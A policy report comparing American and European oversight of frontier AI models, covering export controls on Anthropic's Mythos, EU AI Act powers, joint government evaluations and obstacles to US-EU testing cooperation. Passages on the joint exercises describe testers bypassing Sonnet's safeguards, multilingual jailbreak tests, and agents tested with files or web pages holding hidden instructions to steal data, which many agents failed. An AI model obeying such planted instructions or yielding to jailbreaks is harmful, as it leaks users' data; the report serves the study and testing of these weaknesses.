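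There is no public record that the Commission has taken a measure under Article 93, or fined a developer of a general-purpose model, since its powers began in August.

### Comparing the two

The American government can act much faster than the EU. Anthropic's models were offline within hours of Lutnick's letter, with no hearing beforehand and, according to Kessler, no review by other departments. Had the same report about Fable 5 reached the Commission this autumn, officials could have used the emergency power in their new procedural rules only if the developer appeared to have broken the Act, and a narrow bypass would not obviously be a breach. Otherwise they would have had to ask questions, consult the member states and perhaps arrange an evaluation, which could easily have taken longer than the 18 days of the American episode. The EU can also restrict a model only in its own market, whereas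 Lutnick stopped the models everywhere.

Speed matters when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because withdrawing them afterwards achieves almost nothing. It mattered less in June, when the developer could have tightened a filter or switched off the model at any time.

The EU offers developers more legal certainty, though less than its detailed articles suggest. A company can look up which measures it may face, how large the fine could be and which court will hear its appeal. It can't yet know what counts as a "serious and substantiated concern", or whether Article 93 applies to a model before it is on the market. An American developer knows that officials will want to see a model as capable as Mythos, but not what findings would lead them to stop it. Tech Policy Press calls export controls a blunt tool, and companies have had little guidance since June about when the government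 might use it again.

Neither the Commerce Department nor the European Commission has been very open. The department did not announce its order or publish its reasons, and the public learned of both from Anthropic and from journalists who obtained the letters. The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests for information, but it would have to give reasons for a formal decision, which critics could then dispute.

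The American arrangement leaves more room for abuse. One cabinet member could decide who had access to Mythos 5 and change the list at any time. It was natural to suspect retaliation, because the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Officials also held back a model from OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, and that is some evidence against retaliation. But they asked OpenAI and ordered Anthropic, and without published criteria nobody can tell whether the difference came from the models, from how cooperative each company had been, or from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department.

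In Brussels, the more likely failure is inaction. The officials who would have to defend a withdrawal in court work in a small office and face companies with far larger legal teams, so they may prefer to keep sending questions.

Congress could make the American process much less arbitrary while keeping most of its speed. The Center for American Progress wants the government to have a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the decision. A law could, for instance, let the government stop a release for 14 days if it published its reasons, and require a judge's approval for any longer ban. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to defend the order against Fable 5 in court by 26 June, the day he sent his second letter.

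## What governments have tested and shared together

Governments that test AI models also cooperate with each other, and the table below sorts this cooperation into four grades. The lowest is talk, such as a speech at a summit. Next come shared methods, such as common guidance on how to run a test, and then joint tests of a publicly available model. The highest grade is shared access to an unreleased model, because a second government can then check a finding while the developer still has time to act on it.

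| Item | Who took part | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | US, Britain | Shared access to an unreleased model |
| International network's first exercise, 2024 | US, Britain, Singapore | Tests run in common |
| Network's second and third exercises, 2025 | EU, Britain and seven other members, without the US | Tests run in common |
| Network's testing guide, July 2026 | All ten members | Shared methods |
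| Trade and Technology Council, 2024 | US, EU | Talk, and a shared list of AI terms |
| Von der Leyen's appeals, June and September 2026 | EU, addressing the US and developers | Talk |
| Cryptography findings, December 2026 | US, Britain | Shared findings, apparently without the models |

### The American and British tests of 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) both tested two unreleased models: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The developers received the findings before release. The public received them four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

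US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary" tests of biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The two institutes helped each other with methods and with interpreting the results. US AISI mainly used public tests, while most of UK AISI's tests were private. This division of work was sensible, because outsiders can repeat public tests and a model is less likely to have seen private ones in training.

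These are the main scores, each beside that of the best older model in the same test:

| Test | Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking exercises | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Britain: "apprentice" hacking exercises | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Britain: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
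| Britain: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the differences between models are small. On the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 exercises and the best older model solved 14. The difference was larger for o1, which solved 18, including three cryptography exercises that no other model solved. But the test counted an exercise as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and o1's average success rate on a single attempt was 35%.

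The British hacking scores show how hard it is to reuse another tester's numbers. For o1, the table gives the 46% from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The summary page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36%, so one of the two must be wrong. The scores for older models also changed. UK AISI used 47 exercises in both November and December, but no reported apprentice-level score was above 36% in November, and a model already on the market reached 46% in December. UK AISI had presumably changed its tools, its scoring or its choice of comparison models. A foreign official who compared the November and December reports without knowing this could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

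Both institutes easily bypassed the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested. They did not report a safeguard test for o1, and the early version they received lacked some of the protections planned for release. This version also had trouble using software tools, so the testers adapted their own programs to help it recover from errors, but a better version might have scored higher.

In biology, US testers found that Sonnet scored well below human experts on most question sets, but with specialised software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model, so outsiders can't tell whether the two governments agreed about one of the most serious risks.

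Neither government approved or rejected the models. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn against taking the results to mean that the model was safe or appropriate for release. Specialists from the NSA and CISA reviewed transcripts of o1's hacking attempts.

The two institutes have kept working together, and in 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

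### Three exercises by the international network

In November 2024, the US institute also founded a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how several governments can test the same model and get comparable results.

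In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. The teams met weekly and recorded the choices they made. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that at least two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them anyway because it wanted to learn about the testing process.

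Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language on their own systems.

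Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The members were at least as interested in who should grade the answers, so they had another AI model, and then people, judge every response. The AI and human judgments differed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given harmful information after a warning, and the AI judge had treated the warning as sufficient.

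Testers also applied different standards. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests that were meant to be malicious were not malicious under Canadian law. Such differences matter much more for tests of refusals than for tests of whether a model can break into a network, because governments have to agree on what a model should refuse before they can share a score.

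The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. In the fraud and leak tests, members gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and web search. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the request was harmless but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data.

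The agents behaved safely less often than the chat models had in the second exercise. The better of the two agents passed 46% of its tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Some failures were unrelated to safety. In English, for example, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The models and tasks also differed from those in the second exercise, so the scores are only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

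Grading became harder too. AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, or about 23 to 64 tasks in a set of 156. Human graders also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend that graders agree on each task's pass mark beforehand, which would prevent some of these disputes.

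A small group of members did most of the technical work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that the leading institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools in every exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks but ran no models. The EU's AI Office ran tests or variations of its own in the third exercise, so its staff had some practice testing agents before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

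The participant lists also show that the United States and the EU have not yet tested a model together through the network. American testers took part only in the first exercise, which the EU did not help to run, and the EU took part in the other two. The models in the first two exercises were already public, and nothing in the third report suggests that its models were unreleased.

### The network's new name and first guide

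In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change after CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego. Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

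The United States remains a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values" and will continue to advocate for US interests. This isn't necessarily bad for the EU, because CAISI has to explain its methods if it wants other governments to adopt them.

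Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is mainly for private evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It advises them to define what they want to measure, check whether a benchmark has become too easy, and compare automatic grades with human grades on a sample of answers.

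Some of the guide's advice addresses problems that the joint exercises had exposed. Under the guide, evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they may have to prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. Two governments could therefore follow the guide, prompt the same model differently and get different scores. Evaluators should also record each change they make to a test and its effect, so that a second government could work out why the scores differ.

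The guide builds on draft guidance from NIST and also cites the EU's Code of Practice, which requires tests to be reproducible and to give results that hold outside the test. American and European testers therefore already have one document that both their governments helped to write. However, it doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to interpret results. Release decisions usually depend on these subjects. The network plans to work on agents next.

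Members have also begun to discuss what they can tell each other. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. That rule is reasonable for publication, but two governments that want to check each other's work would need to share some of the withheld material privately.

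### Talks between Washington and Brussels

The United States and the EU once had their own forum, the Trade and Technology Council. At its meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides promised a dialogue in which scientists from the EU's new AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute would exchange information on benchmarks, risks and future trends. The Council also published an updated list of AI terms with agreed definitions. The heads of the two bodies opened the dialogue that July. Its agenda covered marking AI-generated content, public computing infrastructure and uses of AI such as weather forecasting, but not the testing of frontier models.

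Little of this is still in place. The Council is no longer active, according to *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies and markets with the US government, which may or may not cover testing. It is unclear whether the AI Office and CAISI still hold their own dialogue. Their clearest remaining link is the international network.

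The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made it more obvious that the EU needed a better link with the United States. Five days after they took effect, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives in Evian, France, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that the two sides needed to be "strong partners in AI". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*, she argued that Europe and America use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if their citizens and companies can safely use the best models.

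No agreement on testing is known to have followed von der Leyen's appeal. The EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, when the restrictions began. ENISA officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day, but the agency did not get to test a Mythos model until September.

On 16 September, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development where safety requires it. She also called for countries to collaborate on testing. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) names Canada and Britain as likely further guests but does not mention the US government. It makes sense to talk directly to the developers because they control access to their models, but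 eight days after the speech, news broke that the White House had asked two of them to keep new models from a close ally.

### The dispute over British access

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the next day. President Trump had met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days before the story appeared.

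Anthropic had apparently complied already. It had not given Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and its announcement limited the model to a group of US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to reach more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

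Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official gave Politico another reason: "Because they're American companies". The official also described the request to hold the models as existing policy for every new frontier model.

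The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage if someone stole it from a tester, and in July agents in UK AISI's exercises had acted against real organisations. But Anthropic had let METR test Mythos 5.1, so it did not regard outside testing of the model as too dangerous in itself. Excluding UK AISI also had a disadvantage for the United States, because American companies use its findings to fix their safeguards.

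The White House asked only to test models first, but that could still have ended most British pre-release testing. If the British had to wait for a full 30-day American review of a nearly finished model, they could test it before launch only if the developer postponed the launch.

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters repeated the report the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, and described the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had replied to Reuters by then.

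The White House interrupted Britain's access for a few weeks just by asking. No public document sets out the request or its withdrawal. Officials could make the same request about the next model, and Britain would have no legal way to insist on access.

### Who learned of the cryptography findings

Governments can also share findings from an unreleased model without sharing the model itself. In December 2026, they shared information about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which Anthropic and OpenAI had each found while testing unreleased models.

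Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the encryption flaws their models had found and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

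These conflicting warnings rattled markets (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*), and the government and the companies worked together to calm them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the warnings concerned their findings. The flaws they found lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long the US government knew before it warned anyone.

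Britain learned of the findings from the United States. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that, after an American briefing, the country's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat. The agency is part of GCHQ, the NSA's long-standing intelligence partner, so the briefing may well have gone through intelligence channels rather than the AI testing institutes.

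Sharing a finding in this way works unusually well for cryptography, because mathematicians who receive the details of a weakness can check it themselves, whichever model found it. But to check a report that a model scored 40% on a biology test or usually obeys its instructions, a second government needs access to that model.

It is unclear whether the United States or the companies briefed any EU body. European banks and governments have as much reason as British ones to know which algorithms to replace first. The AI Act probably did not require the companies to tell the Commission, because its reporting duty covers serious incidents, and a mathematical discovery made during a test has not yet harmed anyone. The Commission has known which companies to ask since 5 December, and it could try to obtain the details with a formal request for information. Anthropic and OpenAI might object that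 the Act does not cover research on unreleased models.

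## Obstacles to a joint US and EU arrangement

No law forbids CAISI and the AI Office from testing an unreleased model together. They could begin with an unclassified biology test on a model whose developer agrees. But seven obstacles would complicate even that, and some make others worse.

### Different purposes

The United States tests frontier models mainly to protect its national security. The EU cannot simply adopt the same purpose, because under its founding treaty national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Accordingly, Article 2 of the AI Act does not affect the member states' security powers, and it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

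The division of authority between the European Commission and national governments limits what American and European testers can discuss. For example, the NSA might want to know whether a model's attacks resemble those of a foreign spy service. The Europeans who could answer work for the EU's 27 national governments, which could tell the Commission that the subject is outside its authority.

The Act's national security exclusion does not cover a commercial model that ordinary customers also use, because the model's use is not exclusively for national security. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that EU law applied to telecoms companies even when a government made them hand data to its intelligence agencies.

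The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to public health and "public security". The European Commission cites hacking and biology as examples in its July action plan, and CAISI tests for both. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats. CAISI had already given it a contract for similar work. If one organisation can write biology tests for both governments, their purposes must be fairly similar, at least in that field.

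### American secrets in European hands

The US hacking benchmark is classified, so the EU's AI Office cannot run it or check its results without the US government's permission. The section on sharing assessments in Executive Order 14409 mentions developers and researchers but not allied governments.

The Council of the EU's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) provides a legal channel for sharing classified information but does not oblige either side to share any. It covers the Commission, and therefore the AI Office. Officials who receive American classified information need a work-related reason and, for anything marked CONFIDENTIAL or above, a security clearance. They may not use the information for a new purpose, or pass it to anyone else, without written American approval.

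Some details of the US-EU agreement on classified information would make a hacking benchmark awkward to share. Classified documents from the United States normally go to the Council's registry, which forwards them to the member states and the Commission. The United States could ask to limit them to named officials, but the agreement treats that as an exception. The Council of the EU's *Exchange of EU classified information (EUCI) with third States and international organisations* (2014) lists the limits on what the EU can send in return. The EU could send the United States material classified up to TOP SECRET, but electronically only up to CONFIDENTIAL, two levels lower.

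A classified benchmark is harder to share than a report because it is software that has to run on a secure network with access to the model being tested. To use one, the EU's AI Office would need either a secure site in Europe with its own copy of the model, or staff with security clearances who could travel to an American site.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect developers' trade secrets and source code, as well as security interests. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" only if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that guarantees adequate protection.

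No such arrangement between the AI Office and CAISI is publicly known. CAISI may not qualify for one because it is not a regulator. It might qualify under a generous reading, as the American body with the closest equivalent job, but a developer that wanted to keep its documents from US officials could dispute that reading.

| Information | Can the AI Office receive it? | Can it pass the information on? |
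|---|---|---|
| A classified American test or result | Yes, if Washington releases it and cleared staff need it | Only with written American approval |
| An unclassified CAISI finding | Yes, if CAISI's agreement with the developer allows it | Depends on the terms, and on Article 78 if it contains trade secrets |
| A developer's confidential documents | Yes, voluntarily or on request | To a foreign regulator, under a confidentiality arrangement |
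| The EU's own classified findings | Yes, under the Commission's security rules | To the United States, under the 2007 agreement |

The United States and the EU have already solved a harder problem, which was how to launch satellites containing classified equipment for Galileo, the EU's navigation system, from American soil. The Council of the EU's *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2024) gives European staff exclusive access to the equipment on an American launch base, with narrow exceptions for customs checks and security investigations. The United States could protect a benchmark in much the same way. American staff would run it while European officials watched, and the officials would learn the score without seeing the tasks.

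Many joint tests would not need any of this, as the American and British tests of 2024 showed.

### A tester that can also fine

The AI Office prefers to talk to developers before it uses its enforcement powers, but anything a developer says could still help the Commission build a case against that developer. CAISI has no enforcement powers, which is one reason developers show it unfinished models.

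CAISI has a strong reason not to share its findings with the AI Office. If it reported a weakness in an unreleased model, European officials would know what to ask the developer for, and their inquiries could lead to a fine. The maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. After such a case, other developers might show CAISI less.

In the October investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, volunteered documents led to formal requests for more, which gives developers some reason to worry. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. However, the threat of a fine doesn't stop all voluntary sharing, especially when a company hopes to look more helpful than a competitor. OpenAI offered access in May, when everyone knew that enforcement would begin in August.

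Christoph's account of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, suggests that talks could quickly turn into a case. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms. But none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year, so a developer would usually have time to fix a problem before being fined.

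The Commission could promise not to use CAISI's findings as evidence. The Court of Justice considered a similar restriction in 1992, when it ruled that Spanish authorities could not use information that banks had given the Commission for another purpose as evidence against those banks. The authorities could still take the information into account when deciding whether to open their own case. A promise about AI would likewise prevent the most direct harm to a developer, but officials could still use the findings to decide what to investigate.

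Classified findings already have stronger protection, because the 2007 agreement forbids any use that the US government has not approved. A developer might therefore prefer CAISI to classify a damaging result before sharing it.

CAISI may also have less confidential information to protect than it seems, because a developer might have to give CAISI's written report to the EU itself if the report counts as an external evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice. American secrecy rules could prevent this, and a cautious developer could avoid it by asking CAISI to deliver its findings orally.

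The EU's planned evaluation body will be separate from the regulator, which should help a little because CAISI could work with the body's scientists instead of the officials who propose fines. But the Commission also wants the body to support its regulatory work, so developers will want to know what the body's staff are allowed to tell the AI Office.

### Trade secrets and theft

A developer takes a risk each time it gives another organisation access to a model, and a joint arrangement adds organisations. If each one had a 1% chance of losing a model's weights in a given year, and their failures were unrelated, three would have a combined chance of:

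1 − 0.99^3 ≈ 3%

The 1% is only an assumption, but the risk rises almost in proportion to the number of copies. The risk also depends on who works for each government. The consortium building biological tests for the AI Office includes SecureBio, the research group FAR.AI and several other organisations, and any of them that ran those tests on an unreleased model would need access to it.

American developers may doubt that EU officials can keep their information confidential, whereas Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours secrecy and makes it harder for regulators to get information. The Act's text gives some support to both concerns. It requires officials to protect trade secrets without hindering enforcement, but does not specify which takes priority when the two conflict.

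Most tests don't require another copy of the weights. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and give both governments access to the same version through separate accounts, which it can close after testing. The calculation above would then hardly apply, because nobody outside the company would have the weights.

Remote access leaves other risks. Someone could steal a tester's login and misuse a version of the model with weak safeguards, or a government could leak the details of a jailbreak. Governments already accept these risks when they test alone, and a second tester increases them without adding new kinds. The classified benchmark is the exception, because it might force the developer to put a copy of the model on a government network.

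### American control over foreign access

In June 2026, American export controls applied to foreign officials who wanted to test a model. The order to Anthropic covered access by any "foreign person", which the export regulations define to include foreign governments and their agencies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders from international partners, so the backing of a friendly government did not exempt them.

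The licence requirement would have especially affected the AI Office, because the European Commission accepts only EU citizens for the office's new enforcement posts (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Testers in those posts would have needed a licence to use the model, even at Anthropic's offices in California, unless they also had American citizenship or permanent residence.

Since the June controls ended, no export rule is known to single out government testing. Whether export rules would restrict European testing of a future model may depend on how officials get access to it. Sending the weights to a computer in Brussels would be an export in the ordinary sense, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for it. It is less clear whether remote use counts as an export, because the June order contradicted the department's older opinions that it does not.

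An American developer could receive conflicting orders if the European Commission demanded access to a model under the AI Act and the US Commerce Department forbade the developer to provide it. Refusing the Commission could lead to a large fine, but breaking American export law can lead to prison, so the developer would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department. It might then delay or cancel the model's European launch.

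The US government can also get what it wants without a formal rule, as it did with Britain for a few weeks in September. According to Conner (2026), it is unclear whether the secret US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The European Commission is planning guidance on access to models with strong hacking skills, which should include steps to take if a developer or "a third-country authority" cuts off Europe's access.

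The US government could easily remove this obstacle for a while. A letter like the one that restored listed organisations' access to Mythos 5 could cover the AI Office, and ENISA's later access to that model suggests that the government doesn't object to every European tester. But the Commerce Secretary could withdraw such permission just as easily, so European officials could hardly plan a year of joint tests around it.

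### Staff, money, computers and clearances

Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures before the enforcement powers began. Only the safety unit's staff are comparable with American and British testers, because the office also does legal work and promotes AI in Europe.

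| | CAISI | AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 40, if the whole budget went on people | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | Part of the Commission's own budget | About eight times CAISI's |
| Computing | Anthropic has promised some for tests of its models | Could draw on the EU's public supercomputers | Can use Britain's public AI supercomputers |
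| Clearances | Can test in classified settings, with help from other agencies | Each official's home country decides | British government vetting |

The figure for CAISI is a rough estimate. If a skilled tester costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, then:

$10 million ÷ $250,000 = 40 people

CAISI needs money for computing, so it can probably afford fewer staff than its full budget would cover, though it borrows experts from other agencies. The AI Office's safety unit seems about as large as CAISI, but it has to supervise more companies and defend its decisions in court.

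Fortune reported in July that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people, and the Commission expects about 40 contract posts in 2027 if the budget allows. These figures may partly describe the same posts. If they don't, and the Commission fills them all, the office will have nearly 220 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

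The 2027 contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. Specialists who could join an AI company or UK AISI may find these terms unattractive, and at least two AI Office employees had already left for UK AISI in 2025. The contracts are also poorly suited to classified work because the eligibility conditions do not include a security clearance, and the 2007 agreement requires each official's home government to carry out the clearance investigation. If the investigation took six months, a tester would spend half of the first contract without access to classified US information.

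Staff shortages make cooperation harder to set up, because someone has to negotiate the terms and prepare the secure rooms. They also make cooperation more worthwhile, because the two offices could divide the testing. For example, CAISI could test a model for biological risks while the AI Office tested its safeguards. Money can solve this obstacle more directly than the others, though even a well-funded office needs time to find good people.

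### Politics in Washington and Brussels

The Trump administration has repeatedly opposed international control of AI. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that America would not accept them tightening rules on its technology companies. In September 2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation.

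The dispute extends to trade. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies, and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to those countries. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States.

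An American official who gave Brussels a damaging test result could be accused of helping a foreign government to fine an American company. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the two systems in its title. The White House may have less use for a regulator's findings because its own scheme relies mostly on companies' promises.

European leaders also worry about depending on foreign AI. After the June controls, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on the United States. A month later, the European Commission warned that Europe could remain a "vulnerable user" of foreign AI that others can "suddenly switch off". It wants Europe to build its own frontier models, which it thinks will need hundreds of billions of euros of investment. The chapter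 on international partners in the Commission's plan mentions the G7, the UN, NATO and the testing network, but not the United States.

The American benchmark is secret, which adds to the distrust. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump’s new AI executive order* argues that an opaque system undermines public trust at home and abroad. A European minister would find it hard to defend a model's release by citing a test that no European had seen.

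Still, each side has reasons to compromise. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* points out that the administration's own AI Action Plan aims to spread American AI and standards around the world. Foreign customers will be more willing to buy American models if their own governments can examine them. Europe will depend on American models for years even if its investments succeed, so its officials need to learn about dangerous ones early. The White House also reversed its policy on British testing within weeks, which suggests its position depends more on circumstances than on principle.

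### What Britain's experience shows

Britain has had far more access to unreleased American models than the EU has. One explanation is that UK AISI earned trust by testing well, keeping secrets and helping companies fix their safeguards. Another is that GCHQ and the NSA have worked together since the 1940s, and the US government extends some of the resulting trust to British AI testers.

The evidence is mixed on whether cooperation on testing depends on intelligence ties. UK AISI's early tests relied on agreements with developers, not on exchanges of secret intelligence. But the American briefing about the cryptography findings went to a part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

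Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain, the United States and New Zealand, and both take part in the international testing network. Yet neither is publicly known to have tested unreleased American models on a scale close to Britain's. An intelligence partnership is evidently not enough to get such access. Britain also had a large testing institute, which gave developers a practical reason to work with it.

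Intelligence ties did not prevent the White House's request in September, which is further evidence against relying on them. These ties may have helped Britain regain access so quickly, but neither government has explained the reversal.

UK AISI also differs from the AI Office in that it cannot fine developers. A developer that shows it a flawed model risks an embarrassing report, but no penalty. This may explain more of Britain's success than its intelligence links do. The idea could be tested in a country with a skilled testing institute, no power to fine developers and no intelligence alliance with Washington. Singapore and Japan come close, but so far they are known mainly for joint tests of models that were already public.

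The EU could probably earn access for unclassified tests through good work and firm limits on how the Commission uses the results. Officials will share classified tests, however, only with people their intelligence agencies trust. The EU as a body lacks that kind of trusted partnership, although some member states have their own close ties to American agencies. The 2007 agreement leaves existing arrangements between Washington and individual member states in place.

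### Which obstacles are hardest to remove

This section ranks the obstacles from hardest to easiest, based on who would have to act and whether a later government could easily undo the solution.

| Rank | Obstacle | Who would have to act | What makes it hard or easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Politics | The White House and EU leaders | A new dispute over trade or fines could end cooperation |
| 2 | Control over foreign access | The White House and the Commerce Department | Quick to lift, and just as quick to restore |
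| 3 | The double role | The Commission, perhaps with a change in the law | A promise can limit the use of evidence, but officials can't forget it |
| 4 | Secrecy | The NSA and other American agencies | The legal channel exists, but Washington decides what to send |
| 5 | Capacity | Congress and the EU's budget authorities | Money helps, but hiring and clearances take time |
| 6 | Purpose | Testers on both sides | They already test for many of the same dangers |
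| 7 | Trade secrets and theft | Developers and testers | The model can usually stay on the developer's computers |

Politics ranks just above control over foreign access as an obstacle. The two are close because the same few people in Washington decide both, but politics also affects Brussels. Even if the United States permanently exempted the AI Office from export controls, European leaders might still refuse to rely on American tests.

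American policy seems to be a greater obstacle than the Commission's double role. The Commission can limit how it uses shared findings and still keep its power to fine developers, and that limit would become more believable if the Commission kept it for several years. EU officials can't make American policy more believable in the same way. The double role could still arguably rank first, since the EU will not give up its power to fine developers and probably shouldn't.

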